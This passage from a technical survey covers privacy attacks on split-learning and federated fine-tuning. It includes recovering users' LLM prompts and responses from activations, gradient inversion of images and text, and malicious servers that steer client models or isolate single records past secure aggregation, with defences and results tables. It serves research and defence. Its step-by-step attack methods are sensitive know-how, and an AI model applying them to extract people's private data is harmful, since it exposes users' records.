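In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) measured how well a server can recover the client's prompt and the model's response when it has the published head and tail but not the fine-tuned ones. The client runs four layers at each end of the model, and the server runs the remaining 20 to 24. The attack takes place after training, while the client is using the model, so the server sees no gradients.

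The server needs different methods to recover the prompt and the response. The model itself predicted the response, so the server can feed the body's output into the published tail and read off nearly the same words, a method called model completion. This fails on the prompt, which a person wrote, so Gu and colleagues train BiSR's inversion network on 50 auxiliary texts to recover it. Their attack, PIDI, joins the drafts of the prompt and response, then refines them by searching for embeddings that reproduce the head's activations when run through the published head.

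The search covers the text in stretches of 50 tokens. In this type of model, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the server can settle one stretch before moving on to the next. After the last stretch, it makes a final pass over the whole text.

The table shows recovery for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on questions about company finances. The score is BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much two texts overlap in runs of consecutive words.

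| Attack | What the server uses | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from a blank start | Published head | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Inversion network alone | Published head, 50 texts | 0.582 | 0.199 |
| Model completion alone | Published tail | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| BiSR without gradients | Published head, 50 texts | 0.750 | 0.580 |
| PIDI | Published head and tail, 50 texts | 0.844 | 0.891 |

Across three models and three datasets, PIDI's average score for prompt and response together ranged from 0.801 to 0.985.

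The first row shows that approximate weights are of little use without a reasonable first guess. In most cases the search made no progress without one, but 50 texts were enough to overcome this. Those texts were a favourable sample, because they came from the training part of the dataset that supplied the private prompts. With even fewer texts the first guess gets worse, but Gu and colleagues report that the refinement makes up for most of the loss.

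Keeping more layers on the client weakens the attack somewhat. With three layers at each end, PIDI scored 0.954 on prompts. With six, it scored 0.623 on prompts and 0.828 on responses. But the client then runs 12 of the model's 28 layers, which is a heavy load for an organisation that chose split learning because it lacked computing power.

An obvious countermeasure is to move the client's weights away from the published ones. In *DualGuard*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the client does this by training its head and tail locally before the joint training begins. ADMI, a defence by Gu and colleagues, uses a similar warm-up with an added adapter. It also penalises a tail whose predictions stay close to those of the published tail, and limits how much information about the prompt the head's activations can carry. Gu and colleagues compared both defences with older methods, on the same model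 and dataset as above. The task score measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers.

| Defence | Prompt recovered by PIDI | Response recovered by PIDI | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.560 |
| Noise on activations (DP-Forward) | 0.662 | 0.780 | 0.549 |
| Dropping most activations | 0.471 | 0.763 | 0.554 |
| Replacing words before sending (CusText) | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.507 |
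| DualGuard | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.459 |
| ADMI | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.516 |

DualGuard hides the prompt but leaves much of the response exposed. On a set of general instructions, PIDI recovered the response with a score of 0.986 despite DualGuard, compared with 0.895 with no defence. Gu and colleagues explain that the large body still has nearly its published weights, and so moves the tail back towards its own original weights during joint training.

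ADMI does much better on average, but with Qwen2.5-7B on the general instructions, it only lowered the score for recovering the response by model completion alone from 0.807 to 0.757. Gu and colleagues' server also keeps using the published head and tail against every defence. An attacker that knew of ADMI could run the same warm-up on similar text and attack with the resulting layers, which might be closer to the client's real ones.

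### A server that has the weights at every step

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest assumption, which is that the server has the clients' exact weights after every local step. Many clients fine-tune the head and tail together, and the server averages their versions after each round. It would therefore have the exact weights at the start of a round even without this assumption, and would fall behind only while the clients train. In the federated experiments each client takes only four steps per round, so the assumption gives the server little extra knowledge.

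In the U-shaped protocol, the client keeps the labels, which would otherwise reveal its text. A server with a copy of the tail can still infer the text by running the client's activations through the body and tail and reading off the predicted next word at each position. Jin and colleagues call this Direct Forward. They also tested BiSR and two attacks, TAG and LAMP, that search for text with matching gradients. TAG is a version of gradient inversion for language models, and LAMP adds a preference for natural-sounding sentences.

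They ran the attacks on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets: banking requests, short queries to an assistant, and counselling dialogues. Their measure is ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words regardless of order. With no defence, recovery was as follows:

| Attack | Banking requests | Assistant queries | Counselling dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Forward | 0.11–0.13 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.65–0.71 |
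| TAG | 0.53–0.98 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| LAMP | 0.77–0.98 | 0.81–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| BiSR | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

Direct Forward does well only on the long dialogues, where the model has plenty of context for predicting the next word. BiSR recovers nearly every word in all twelve combinations.

These scores are higher than BiSR's in Gu and colleagues' tests, but exact weights may not be the reason. Jin and colleagues' server also has the gradients, the models and datasets differ, and ROUGE-1 is more lenient than BLEU because it ignores word order. Neither team ran the same attack with both the published and the exact weights, so how much the exact weights help is still unmeasured. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that they cannot help very much for heads of three or four layers, where the published weights are already enough to recover most of the text.

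Noise is a poor defence against this server. Jin and colleagues point out that the server reads the text with the same next-word predictor that the client is trying to improve, so noise strong enough to hide the text also stops the model from learning. Their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the banking requests show how severe this trade-off can be. The model sorts each request into one of 77 categories, and it was 54.3% accurate before any fine-tuning.

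| Defence | Words recovered by BiSR | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 70.9% |
| Noise on the word embeddings | 0.958 | 62.4% |
| Noise on the activations | 0.968 | 52.5% |
| Decorrelation (NoPeek) | 0.974 | 0.0% |
| PrivPair | 0.080 | 66.4% |

Adding noise to the activations left the client worse off than not fine-tuning at all, and the server still recovered almost every word. Decorrelation made the model useless without hiding anything. Both defenses had looked more promising for images.

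PrivPair, Jin and colleagues' own defence, makes part of the client's model secret again by adding two small networks that the client never shares. One distorts the activations before they leave, and the other repairs what comes back from the server. The server still has every layer of the language model, but the activations it receives no longer fit them. Across four models and three datasets, BiSR's recovery fell to between 0 and 0.273, and the other attacks stayed below 0.06. The added networks take about 5% more memory on the client than its own layers, and training takes roughly 40% longer, mostly because the client has to prepare these networks first.

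The protection depends on the server having no pairs of known text and distorted activations. Jin and colleagues left BiSR's inversion network trained on undistorted activations, arguing that the server could not produce such pairs because the distorting network never leaves the client. But the server may be able to obtain them during the preparation phase, when the client trains its two networks by passing public text through the whole model with and without the distortion. The body of the model sits on the server. If the server runs it in this phase too, it receives both distorted and undistorted activations for the same text. It could recover the text from the undistorted activations using the weights it already has, then train an inversion network on that text and the distorted activations.

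## What a passive server can learn from federated updates

A federated server sends out the model weights, so it can compute the gradient a client would have sent back for any picture.

The disputed assumptions are whether the server knows the labels of the client's examples, the client's batch-normalization statistics, or the settings the client trained with (learning rate, batch size, number of local steps), and whether it has a dataset like the client's. Du and colleagues included most of these in their six-level ranking, but the ranking doesn't measure how much each one helps the server.

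### A layer that gives away its input

Suppose one neuron in the model computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from a private record $x$. Call $\delta = \partial L / \partial z$ the neuron's error signal. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

If the record is $(2, 1)$ and the error signal is 0.5, the client sends a weight gradient of $(1, 0.5)$ and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact record, $(2, 1)$. The server doesn't need the label, auxiliary data or the model's weights. The division fails only when the error signal is zero.

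Batches spoil this. Add a second record, $(0, 4)$, with the same error signal. The weight gradients add up to $(1, 2.5)$ and the bias gradients to 1, so the ratio is $(1, 2.5)$. That is the average of the two records and matches neither. (A client that averages its gradients instead of summing them halves both numbers, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

The server recovers a record more accurately when the error signals differ. If another neuron has a signal of $-0.9$ for $(2, 1)$ and $0.01$ for $(0, 4)$, its weight gradient is $(-1.8, -0.86)$ and its bias gradient is $-0.89$. The ratio is about $(2.02, 0.97)$, very close to the first record. Error signals often differ this way in the last layer of a classifier. The neuron for "ship" has a large negative signal for a picture of a ship and usually a signal near zero for everything else. If a batch contains only one ship, the ratio is therefore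 usually close to the layer's input for that picture, but if it contains two, the ratio is a blend of their inputs.

### Searching for data that produce the same gradient

The ratio returns only the input of one layer, and in an image network that layer usually comes last, after many convolutional layers. Most attacks therefore search for data that would have produced the whole update. This is the optimization form of gradient inversion. Write $g$ for the gradient the server received and $g(x', y')$ for the one it computes from a guess:

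1. The server fills a batch $x'$ with random pixels and takes labels $y'$ that it knows, infers or guesses.
2. It runs $x'$ through the current model and computes $g(x', y')$.
3. It measures the mismatch
$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x', y'),\, g\rangle}{\|g(x', y')\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x').$$
4. It changes the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch and returns to step 2, usually thousands of times.

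The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. TV is the penalty on rough images that UnSplit also uses.

DLG ("deep leakage from gradients"), the 2019 attack that began this line of work, minimised the squared distance between the gradients and recovered up to eight small images from simple networks. Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced the cosine version with the smoothness penalty in 2020. Their attack could recover a single high-resolution photograph, or low-resolution images from batches of up to 100.

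The search could not identify the client's batch if many batches produced the same gradient. Du and colleagues prove that another batch must produce the same gradient when the batch contains more pixel values than the model has weights, but real models are rarely that small. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, give the example of a ten-layer network with 4.9 million weights. A batch of 128 handwritten digits has 100,352 pixels, so the server has almost 49 equations for each unknown pixel.

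The paper concludes that the true batch is very probably the only one that produces the observed gradient, and that older attacks fail because their search doesn't find it. In one test on a small network, an older attack stopped at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the true gradient, while adding about 6% noise to every pixel of the real image moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The attack's noisy pictures were therefore not other solutions.

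### Batch statistics and labels

Geiping's attack depended on more information than it seemed to. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that its code gave the server the labels and the private batch's mean and variance at every batch-normalization layer, none of which a federated client needs to send.

A server that has these figures can rescale its guesses exactly as the client rescaled the real images. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on 16 CIFAR-10 images and on one ImageNet photograph, with less and less information:

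- With the exact statistics, the attack worked on both.
- With the averages that a client might release at the end of training, used in place of the batch's own figures, the results were poor.
- When the server computed the statistics from its own guesses and used the released averages only as a guide, it recovered the small images with some details missing. The photograph was unrecognisable.

Knowing the labels also helps the server reconstruct images. It can read the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient, as UnSplit does. For a batch, the methods available in 2021 let it identify which classes were present but not how many images each class had. This matters for a batch of sixteen images from ten classes, which must include repeats. When the server had to search for the labels along with the images, the reconstructions got worse.

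Both obstacles have since shrunk. Fan and colleagues estimate the number of images in each class from the size of the last layer's gradient, then correct the estimate during the search.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes another way batch statistics can leak. In some systems, clients return running averages of their batch statistics along with the weights. With the usual setting, the new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it out, so it can calculate the batch's value. If it sent 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the batch's mean was $10 \times 0.53 - 9 \times 0.50 = 0.80$.

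The calculation is exact if the client took a single step. On 16 CIFAR-10 images and one variant of ResNet-18, the reconstructions' structural similarity to the originals was 0.054 with the calculation and 0.030 with the averages used as they arrived. Both scores are very low, but Valadi and colleagues also judged the reconstructions by eye and found recognisable structure. A client can prevent the calculation by not sending its averages. The server then has to estimate the statistics from similar images, which gave a similarity of 0.040.

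### What a similar dataset adds

An auxiliary dataset is more useful to a federated server than to a split-learning server, because the federated server can run the images through the actual model to get real image-gradient pairs, without a simulator.

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a plain three-layer network on pairs of gradients and the images that produced them, so that it turns a gradient directly into images. The order of images in a batch carries no information, so the training loss uses the ordering of the outputs that best fits the originals. For larger models, they first shrink the gradient by randomly assigning its entries to bins and summing each bin.

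The experiment used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the server's data and its test images as the private ones. The table compares the mean squared errors for a single private image from the inverter, Geiping's search, and GI-GIP, a search that uses an image generator trained on similar data.

| Model and defence | Geiping's search | GI-GIP | Learning To Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, none | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
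| LeNet, only the sign of each entry sent | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| LeNet, 99% of entries set to zero | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| LeNet, random noise added | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-20, none | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-20, only the sign of each entry sent | 0.154 | 0.099 | 0.013 |

GI-GIP performs best on the small, undefended LeNet. On ResNet-20 it does about as well as a blank image, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. The defences had looked strong because researchers had tested them against searches. Sending only signs distorts the comparison a search depends on, but the inverter learns from gradients distorted in the same way. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a gradient contains no recoverable information.

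The inverter did nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat both searches when the client used a defence. The similarity of the server's images to the client's matters more than their number. When the server had only images from the five classes that the client didn't use, the error was very high. Replacing 1% of them (250 images) with images from the client's classes was enough for the inverter to beat both searches against a defended client. Wu and colleagues also found that a server with no images from the client's classes can partly compensate by generating extra training images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as its own photographs. This brought the error on an undefended LeNet to 0.015.

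The method also works on text. On short sentences and a version of the language model BERT, the inverter recovered 62% of the tokens in their correct positions, compared with 8% for TAG, the gradient search for language models. When the server knew only how often each word occurs and trained the inverter on random strings of words, it still recovered 52%.

These tests cover at most four images or one text per update. The inverter is also trained to invert only one version of the weights, so a server would presumably have to train a new inverter for each round it wanted to attack. Training one takes about an hour and a half on Wu and colleagues' hardware.

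*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses the dataset to improve the images that another attack reconstructs. The server computes updates from its own images, attacks those updates, and pairs each blurry reconstruction with its original. It then trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, to turn the reconstructions into the originals. When a real update arrives, the server runs the attack and passes the result through the diffusion model.

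Besides the dataset, Carletti and colleagues assume that the server knows the task, image size, learning rate, batch size and number of local steps. They measure success with DreamSim, an image distance metric tuned to human judgments of similarity.

| Setting | Base attack | With GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| 256 ImageNet photographs, one step, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 16 faces, five passes, ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
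| The same, with private faces from a different collection | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 16 faces, 95% of the update's entries dropped | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 8 photographs, random noise of 0.001 added | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The base attack on the photographs is the Cocktail Party Attack. It starts from the one-layer calculation, treats the blended records from different neurons as mixed signals, and separates them with independent component analysis. For batches of 4 to 256 photographs, GUIDE lowered the distance by 27% on average. Changing the source of the faces cut GUIDE's gain from 46% to 32%, a much smaller loss than FORA's after a similar change.

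The last row shows the method's main limit, which is that the diffusion model has nothing to repair if the base attack returns little more than noise. It is also somewhat unclear what the gains mean, because a model trained on faces can make any blur look more like a face. Carletti and colleagues suggest that some of the repaired faces may be recognisable, but they give no recognition rate. LPIPS, another measure of perceptual distance, got worse for the photographs after repair, which they attribute to a fault in LPIPS.

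### Solving for the data instead

A server can also reconstruct inputs without a dataset if the network is simple enough. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a passive server that knows the model and the gradients but nothing about the data distribution. Its attack, R-CONV, gets the input of the first fully connected layer by division, as in the one-layer example, then works backwards through the convolutional layers by solving linear equations, without any search.

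The gradient of each weight is a known combination of the layer's inputs, so a 5-by-5 convolutional filter gives the server 25 equations per input channel. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 unknowns, so three filters are enough. A 224-by-224 photograph would need more than 2,000 filters, so for early layers the server also uses the weights. It undoes the activation function and solves for the input that produced the layer's output. This works only if the activation function is invertible, and the most common one, ReLU, is not, because it replaces every negative number with zero.

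On single small images, the method's error was 0.0000002, compared with 0.093 for DLG, and it took about six seconds on an ordinary processor. For batches, Eltaras and colleagues rely on images that are the only ones of their class in the batch. With 100 classes, they recovered all 8 images from a batch of 8, 15 from a batch of 16, 24 from a batch of 32 and 32 from a batch of 48.

Repeated labels probably explain most of the missing images. If the batches were random draws from 100 equally common classes, the number of images whose label no other image in the batch shared would average about 7, 14, 23 and 30. The attack depends on a favourable network and protocol instead of knowledge of the data. It needs the exact gradient of a single step, and for batches or larger images it also needs invertible activations.

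### Do the attacks work on realistic systems?

Three studies have tested passive gradient inversion under conditions meant to resemble real training, and they come to different conclusions.

Du and colleagues find the threat limited. They vary one condition at a time, both for attacks that search over pixels and for attacks that search through an image generator. They measure the results with LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images, and treat any image scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

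The number of local steps had the clearest effect. When a client trained on four CIFAR-10 images, the pixel search scored 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Another test compared a server that knew the client's batch size and could imitate its steps with one that treated the whole update as a single step. After ten small batches, the first scored 0.143 and the second 0.145. Knowing the training details made almost no difference in this test, although Du and colleagues had ranked it as a strong assumption.

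Their other findings point the same way:

- **Size.** The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and struggled beyond that.
- **Content.** Reconstructed photographs of clocks showed the outline of the clock but not the time. A generator trained on ImageNet did badly on cartoons and drawings.
- **Training stage.** They attacked nine networks during 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, and the attacks worked only early on. For the network VGG-11, the reconstructions became useless after about 15 rounds.
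- **Architecture.** Cutting even one of the connections that skip over layers in a ResNet made reconstructions much worse.
- **Compression.** Rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks and cost at most 5% in accuracy.

Fan and colleagues disagree, and their attack, FedLeak, is meant to fix the search. It compares only the half of the gradient with the largest entries, since the small ones mostly add noise. At each step it also computes the direction of improvement at a point slightly further along and blends it with the current direction, which stops the search from overshooting. Du and colleagues had already seen a hint that matching part of the gradient can work better. For one network, matching the gradient of a block with 2.27% of the weights gave a better picture than matching all of it.

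In FedLeak, the server knows the learning rate and batch size but has no batch statistics and no data similar to the clients' data. Fan and colleagues chose their test conditions by reviewing published federated systems and industrial software. In their tests, clients fine-tune a pretrained ten-layer ResNet, and the server attacks at intervals during 10,000 rounds.

They report PSNR, which is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to an error of 0.01 and 10 to an error of 0.1, so the blank picture that scored 0.063 on CIFAR-10 would get 12. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 16, FedLeak reached 23.06, and the best of the older attacks without auxiliary data reached 11.26. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue it did worse, and the score fell as clients took more steps:

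| Local steps, 16 images each | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLeak | 18.40 | 16.74 | 15.57 | 14.34 | 13.55 |
| ROGS, which has similar data | 11.33 | 10.98 | 10.88 | 10.74 | 10.43 |

Twelve steps amount to one pass through a client's 200 images. In that setting, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% for ROGS. If that rate held for every client, each update would expose about 39 images. The attack took about 20 minutes to run 10,000 iterations on one graphics card and recovered most of the content in the first 1,000.

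FedLeak's reconstruction quality fell sharply when secure aggregation combined the updates of two clients, and the attack failed with three. Fan and colleagues say the protocol's overhead is why few systems use it. In their test, it added about 700 seconds per client per round, while training took 2.6 seconds.

Valadi and colleagues give the attacker much easier conditions and still find reconstruction improbable. Their server knows the labels and usually faces a client that trained on one image for one step. They attacked five modern image networks in their standard form, trained on ImageNet. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors, which locate and name things in a scene, also resisted the attack in training mode, where normalization uses the current batch.

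Normalization seems to explain part of this. In training mode, a batch-normalization layer uses statistics that depend on the image the server is trying to recover, while in inference mode it uses fixed averages, which makes the image easier to recover. One version of ResNet-18 and one of the detectors resisted the attack in training mode but leaked in inference mode.

To find out why attacks fail, Valadi and colleagues follow a straight line from random noise to the real image. At regular intervals they check whether a step towards the real image reduces the mismatch more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For the three detectors in training mode, at least one random step did better 88% to 97% of the time, so the mismatch could not guide a search from noise towards the image. For two of the networks that resisted on small images, the step towards the real image nearly always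 did better, but the attack still failed. The test also stops working on 224-by-224 images, where random steps reduce the mismatch too little to beat the real direction for any model.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's extra knowledge | Varies by attack, including batch statistics or a trained generator | Learning rate and batch size | Labels; batch statistics, recovered or estimated |
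| Client's training | Up to 10 steps; batches up to 100 | 1 to 12 steps; batches of 16 to 64 | One step, mostly on one image |
| Models | Convolutional networks, mostly trained from scratch | Mostly a pretrained ten-layer ResNet | Modern ImageNet networks; detectors |
| Sign of success | LPIPS of 0.1 or less | PSNR; human judges | Structural similarity; inspection by eye |
| Conclusion | Limited threat | Significant threat | Improbable on modern models |

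The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fan and colleagues also find that the older attacks fail in realistic settings, often scoring no better than a blank picture could. Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the conditions, whereas Fan and colleagues attribute it to the search and offer a better one. Neither Du and colleagues nor Valadi and colleagues tested FedLeak.

Another part comes from how success is defined. FedLeak's average LPIPS in the hardest undefended setting was 0.345, which is a complete failure by Du and colleagues' threshold, yet volunteers recognised one image in five. The average hides the few good reconstructions and doesn't measure the exposure of a patient whose scan is among them.

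More local steps weakened the attacks in both studies, but by different amounts. By Du and colleagues' standard, two steps were enough to defeat the pixel search on CIFAR-10. FedLeak lost quality gradually. Du and colleagues' client repeated the same four images at each step, while Fan and colleagues' client used a fresh batch each time. Fan and colleagues recommend more local steps as a defence, though going from one to twelve lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

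The studies also tested different levels of compression. Fan and colleagues tried rounding gradients to 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits, but not to 2, the setting that Du and colleagues recommend. Rounding to one bit blocked FedLeak but left the model only 10% accurate. Wu and colleagues' inverter, trained on one-bit gradients, defeated that defence on single small images, which suggests that two bits may not stop a server with similar data.

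The conflict between the results of Fan and colleagues and those of Valadi and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both teams tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fan and colleagues' attack, FedLeak, reached a PSNR of 15.64 on tissue images in batches of 32, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise when they tried to reconstruct a single photograph. They used different attacks, images and training histories, and no experiment has shown how much each difference contributed.

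Valadi and colleagues believe that the gradients of modern networks don't expose the image in a form that matching can extract. They may be right about matching, but they explicitly exclude servers that learn to invert gradients from similar data, and they cite an attack that uses a pretrained network to reconstruct 224-by-224 images from vision transformers. They also used one target image per setting and warn that their results don't cover common medical set-ups, which often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images.

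Regulators already have to make decisions based on this evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the country's data-protection authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of patient records, but all three studies tested only images.

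## A server that breaks the protocol

All three studies of realistic systems tested servers that send out the weights an honest server would send. A server that breaks the protocol has more control. In split learning, it can return false gradients to change what the client model computes. In federated learning, it can choose weights that stop one person's record from blending with the rest of the batch.

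### Steering the client model

A passive split-learning server has to work out what the client model $f$ computes, and its simulator may learn the wrong function. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, avoid this problem by making the client imitate the server. In their feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), the server doesn't know the client's architecture, weights, labels or task. It needs only unlabelled data of the same kind as the client's.

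The server trains three networks of its own: a pilot $\tilde f$, a decoder $\tilde f^{-1}$ and a discriminator $D$. Each training step runs like this:

1. The client sends its activations, $f(X)$, as usual.
2. The server trains the pilot and the decoder together on its auxiliary images $X'$, so that $\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(X'))$ comes out close to $X'$. Researchers call such a pair an autoencoder.
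3. The server trains $D$ to give high scores to the pilot's activations and low scores to the client's.
4. The server ignores the real task. It computes the loss $\log(1 - D(f(X)))$ and returns the gradient of that loss at the cut.
5. The client updates $f$ with this gradient, as the protocol requires. Its activations come to resemble the pilot's.

After enough steps, the server applies its decoder to the client's activations and gets the private images.

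SDAR also uses a discriminator, but it pulls the server's simulator towards the client, whereas FSHA pulls the client towards the server. The server in FSHA can therefore choose a target that is easy to invert. Pasquini and colleagues cut the network at four depths, and the final reconstruction error was almost the same each time, though deeper clients took longer to steer. Depth probably gave so little protection because they used a shallow pilot, which a client of any depth has to match. The passive attacks all produced less accurate reconstructions as the client got deeper.

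Steering doesn't remove every ambiguity, as the four-weight client shows. Suppose the pilot copies its input, and the two components of each record are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. The discriminator can push the client only until its activations have the same distribution as the records, and every rotation of the records has that distribution. A client that learned a quarter turn would send $(-1, 2)$ for the record $(2, 1)$, and the server would take $(-1, 2)$ for the private data. Like the passive attacks, this attack has to rely on the structure of photographs and image networks to rule out such cases.

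With auxiliary images held back from the client's own dataset, FSHA needed about 1,000 steps for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and 3,000 for celebrity faces. Pasquini and colleagues then gave the server less suitable data:

| Private images | Server's images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Faces with a wider range of ages and ethnic groups (UTKFace) | Error almost unchanged |
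| UTKFace | CelebA | Error almost unchanged; the attack even recovered infants, whom CelebA lacks |
| Handwritten digits | The same, with one digit removed | Slightly higher error on the missing digit; clearly higher only for 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | STL-10, 10 classes | Recognisable images with altered colours and missing details |
| 10,015 photographs of skin lesions | 900 from another collection | Recognisable images |

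FORA's quality dropped sharply on faces from another collection, which Xu and colleagues attributed partly to differences in alignment. FSHA's quality hardly dropped, but Pasquini and colleagues had cropped and centred both sets of faces with the same tool.

In all these tests the pilot's architecture differed from the client's. Using a similar one made the attack much faster, so Zhu and colleagues write in their table that knowing the architecture "helps".

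The server can also steer the client towards revealing a single property. It replaces the decoder with a simple classifier trained on auxiliary images labelled for that property. Pasquini and colleagues inferred the sex of the people in private photographs with more than 90% accuracy. On a set of 40 people with ten photographs each, the server learned to identify the person in every private picture, but it needed labelled photographs of the same 40 people.

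Decorrelation, the client's penalty for activations that depend on the input, doesn't stop FSHA. The client chooses the penalty's weight, but the server can counter it by scaling up its own loss. When Pasquini and colleagues multiplied the server's loss by 25, the attack succeeded even against penalties too large for ordinary training.

### How much better than a passive attack?

Zhu and colleagues compared FSHA and SDAR on CIFAR-10 at split level 7. SDAR's reconstructions looked only slightly worse than FSHA's. FSHA, whose gradients are unrelated to the client's real task, harmed that task much more, and the training loss fell much faster under SDAR.

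Zhu and colleagues conclude that SDAR is the greater risk in practice, since the client gets a working model and has nothing to notice. This holds for a server with labelled data. FSHA needs no labels, and FORA, the passive attack that also manages without them, failed at its deepest cut. So what a split-learning server gains by cheating is mostly freedom from other assumptions, and only slightly sharper pictures. (Zhu and colleagues also gave FSHA the same networks as SDAR instead of a shallow pilot. This makes the comparison fair but may not show FSHA at its best.)

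### Isolating one record in a large batch

A federated server already has the model, but to recover individual records it must still separate them from the rest of the batch. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers a record exactly if only that record contributed, but gives a blend if several did. With the ReLU activation function, a record contributes to a neuron's gradient only if the neuron's weighted sum plus bias is positive for that record. The server can therefore control which records are blended by choosing weights that determine which records activate each neuron.

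Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, do this with an extra layer, which they call an imprint module. Every neuron in it measures the same simple quantity, such as the average brightness of a photograph, but each has its own threshold. Take the two records from the previous section, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 4)$, each with an error signal of 0.5. Their averages are 1.5 and 2. Suppose one neuron responds to averages above 1 and its neighbour to averages above 1.75:

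| | Records that contribute | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | Both | $(1, 2.5)$ | 1 |
| Threshold 1.75 | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 2)$ | 0.5 |
| Difference | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | 0.5 |

Dividing the last row gives $(2, 1)$, and dividing the middle row gives $(0, 4)$. The subtraction works only if a record has the same error signal in both neurons. The server can arrange this because it also chooses the weights of the later layers.

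The thresholds sort the batch into bins, and the server recovers every record that is alone in its bin. To place the thresholds, the server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies across the users' photographs, which it can get from a small sample of similar images. Fowl and colleagues calculate that 156 bins are enough to exactly recover more than half of a batch of 64 photographs. If the bins are equally likely, the chance that a given image shares its bin with none of the other 63 images is $(155/156)^{63}$, or about 67%.

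The extra layer is large, however. A neuron that reads a whole colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, so a layer of 156 such neurons has about 23 million. In their example, Fowl and colleagues place the layer in front of ResNet-18, which has about 12 million weights. If the model already has a large layer of the right kind, the server only has to change that layer's weights.

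Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, leave the architecture unchanged. Their "trap weights" rescale parts of an existing layer so that each neuron responds to very few records. If a neuron responds to one record in 100, exactly one record in a batch of 100 activates it about 37% of the time, and a layer with many such neurons isolates many different records. The server perfectly reconstructed more than half of the images in batches of 100 from ImageNet, and more than 65% of the texts in batches of 100 film reviews. The attack works even if every image in the batch has the same label, which usually defeats the searches that passive servers run. The server needs about one batch of similar data to tune the weights.

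A third approach changes the last layer of the model. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, choose weights that increase one record's share of the gradient. The server then runs an ordinary search on a gradient that comes almost entirely from one image, the case in which searches work best. The method works with batches of any size. Boenisch and colleagues object that it needs many updates from the same user, and that a phone chosen at random from millions may not take part often enough.

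### Why secure aggregation helps less

Secure aggregation stopped Fan and colleagues' passive attack once the sum covered three clients. Fowl and colleagues' attack can still work, because the server can treat the summed updates of 64 clients with 64 images each as one batch of 4,096. The server can narrow a bin until it catches, on average, one image in 4,096. Such a bin contains exactly one image about 37% of the time, and the server then gets an exact copy of that image after a single round.

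The sum still hides whose photograph it is. Boenisch and colleagues describe an attack that removes this protection too, in which the server sends different weights to different clients. If a neuron can never respond in the models the other clients receive, their gradients for it are zero, so the sum for that neuron comes from the target alone. Shi and colleagues point out that in most of these attacks the aggregation protocol runs exactly as designed. The cryptography hides the individual terms of a sum, but it doesn't check that more than one of them is non-negligible.

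### An attack that can check its own results

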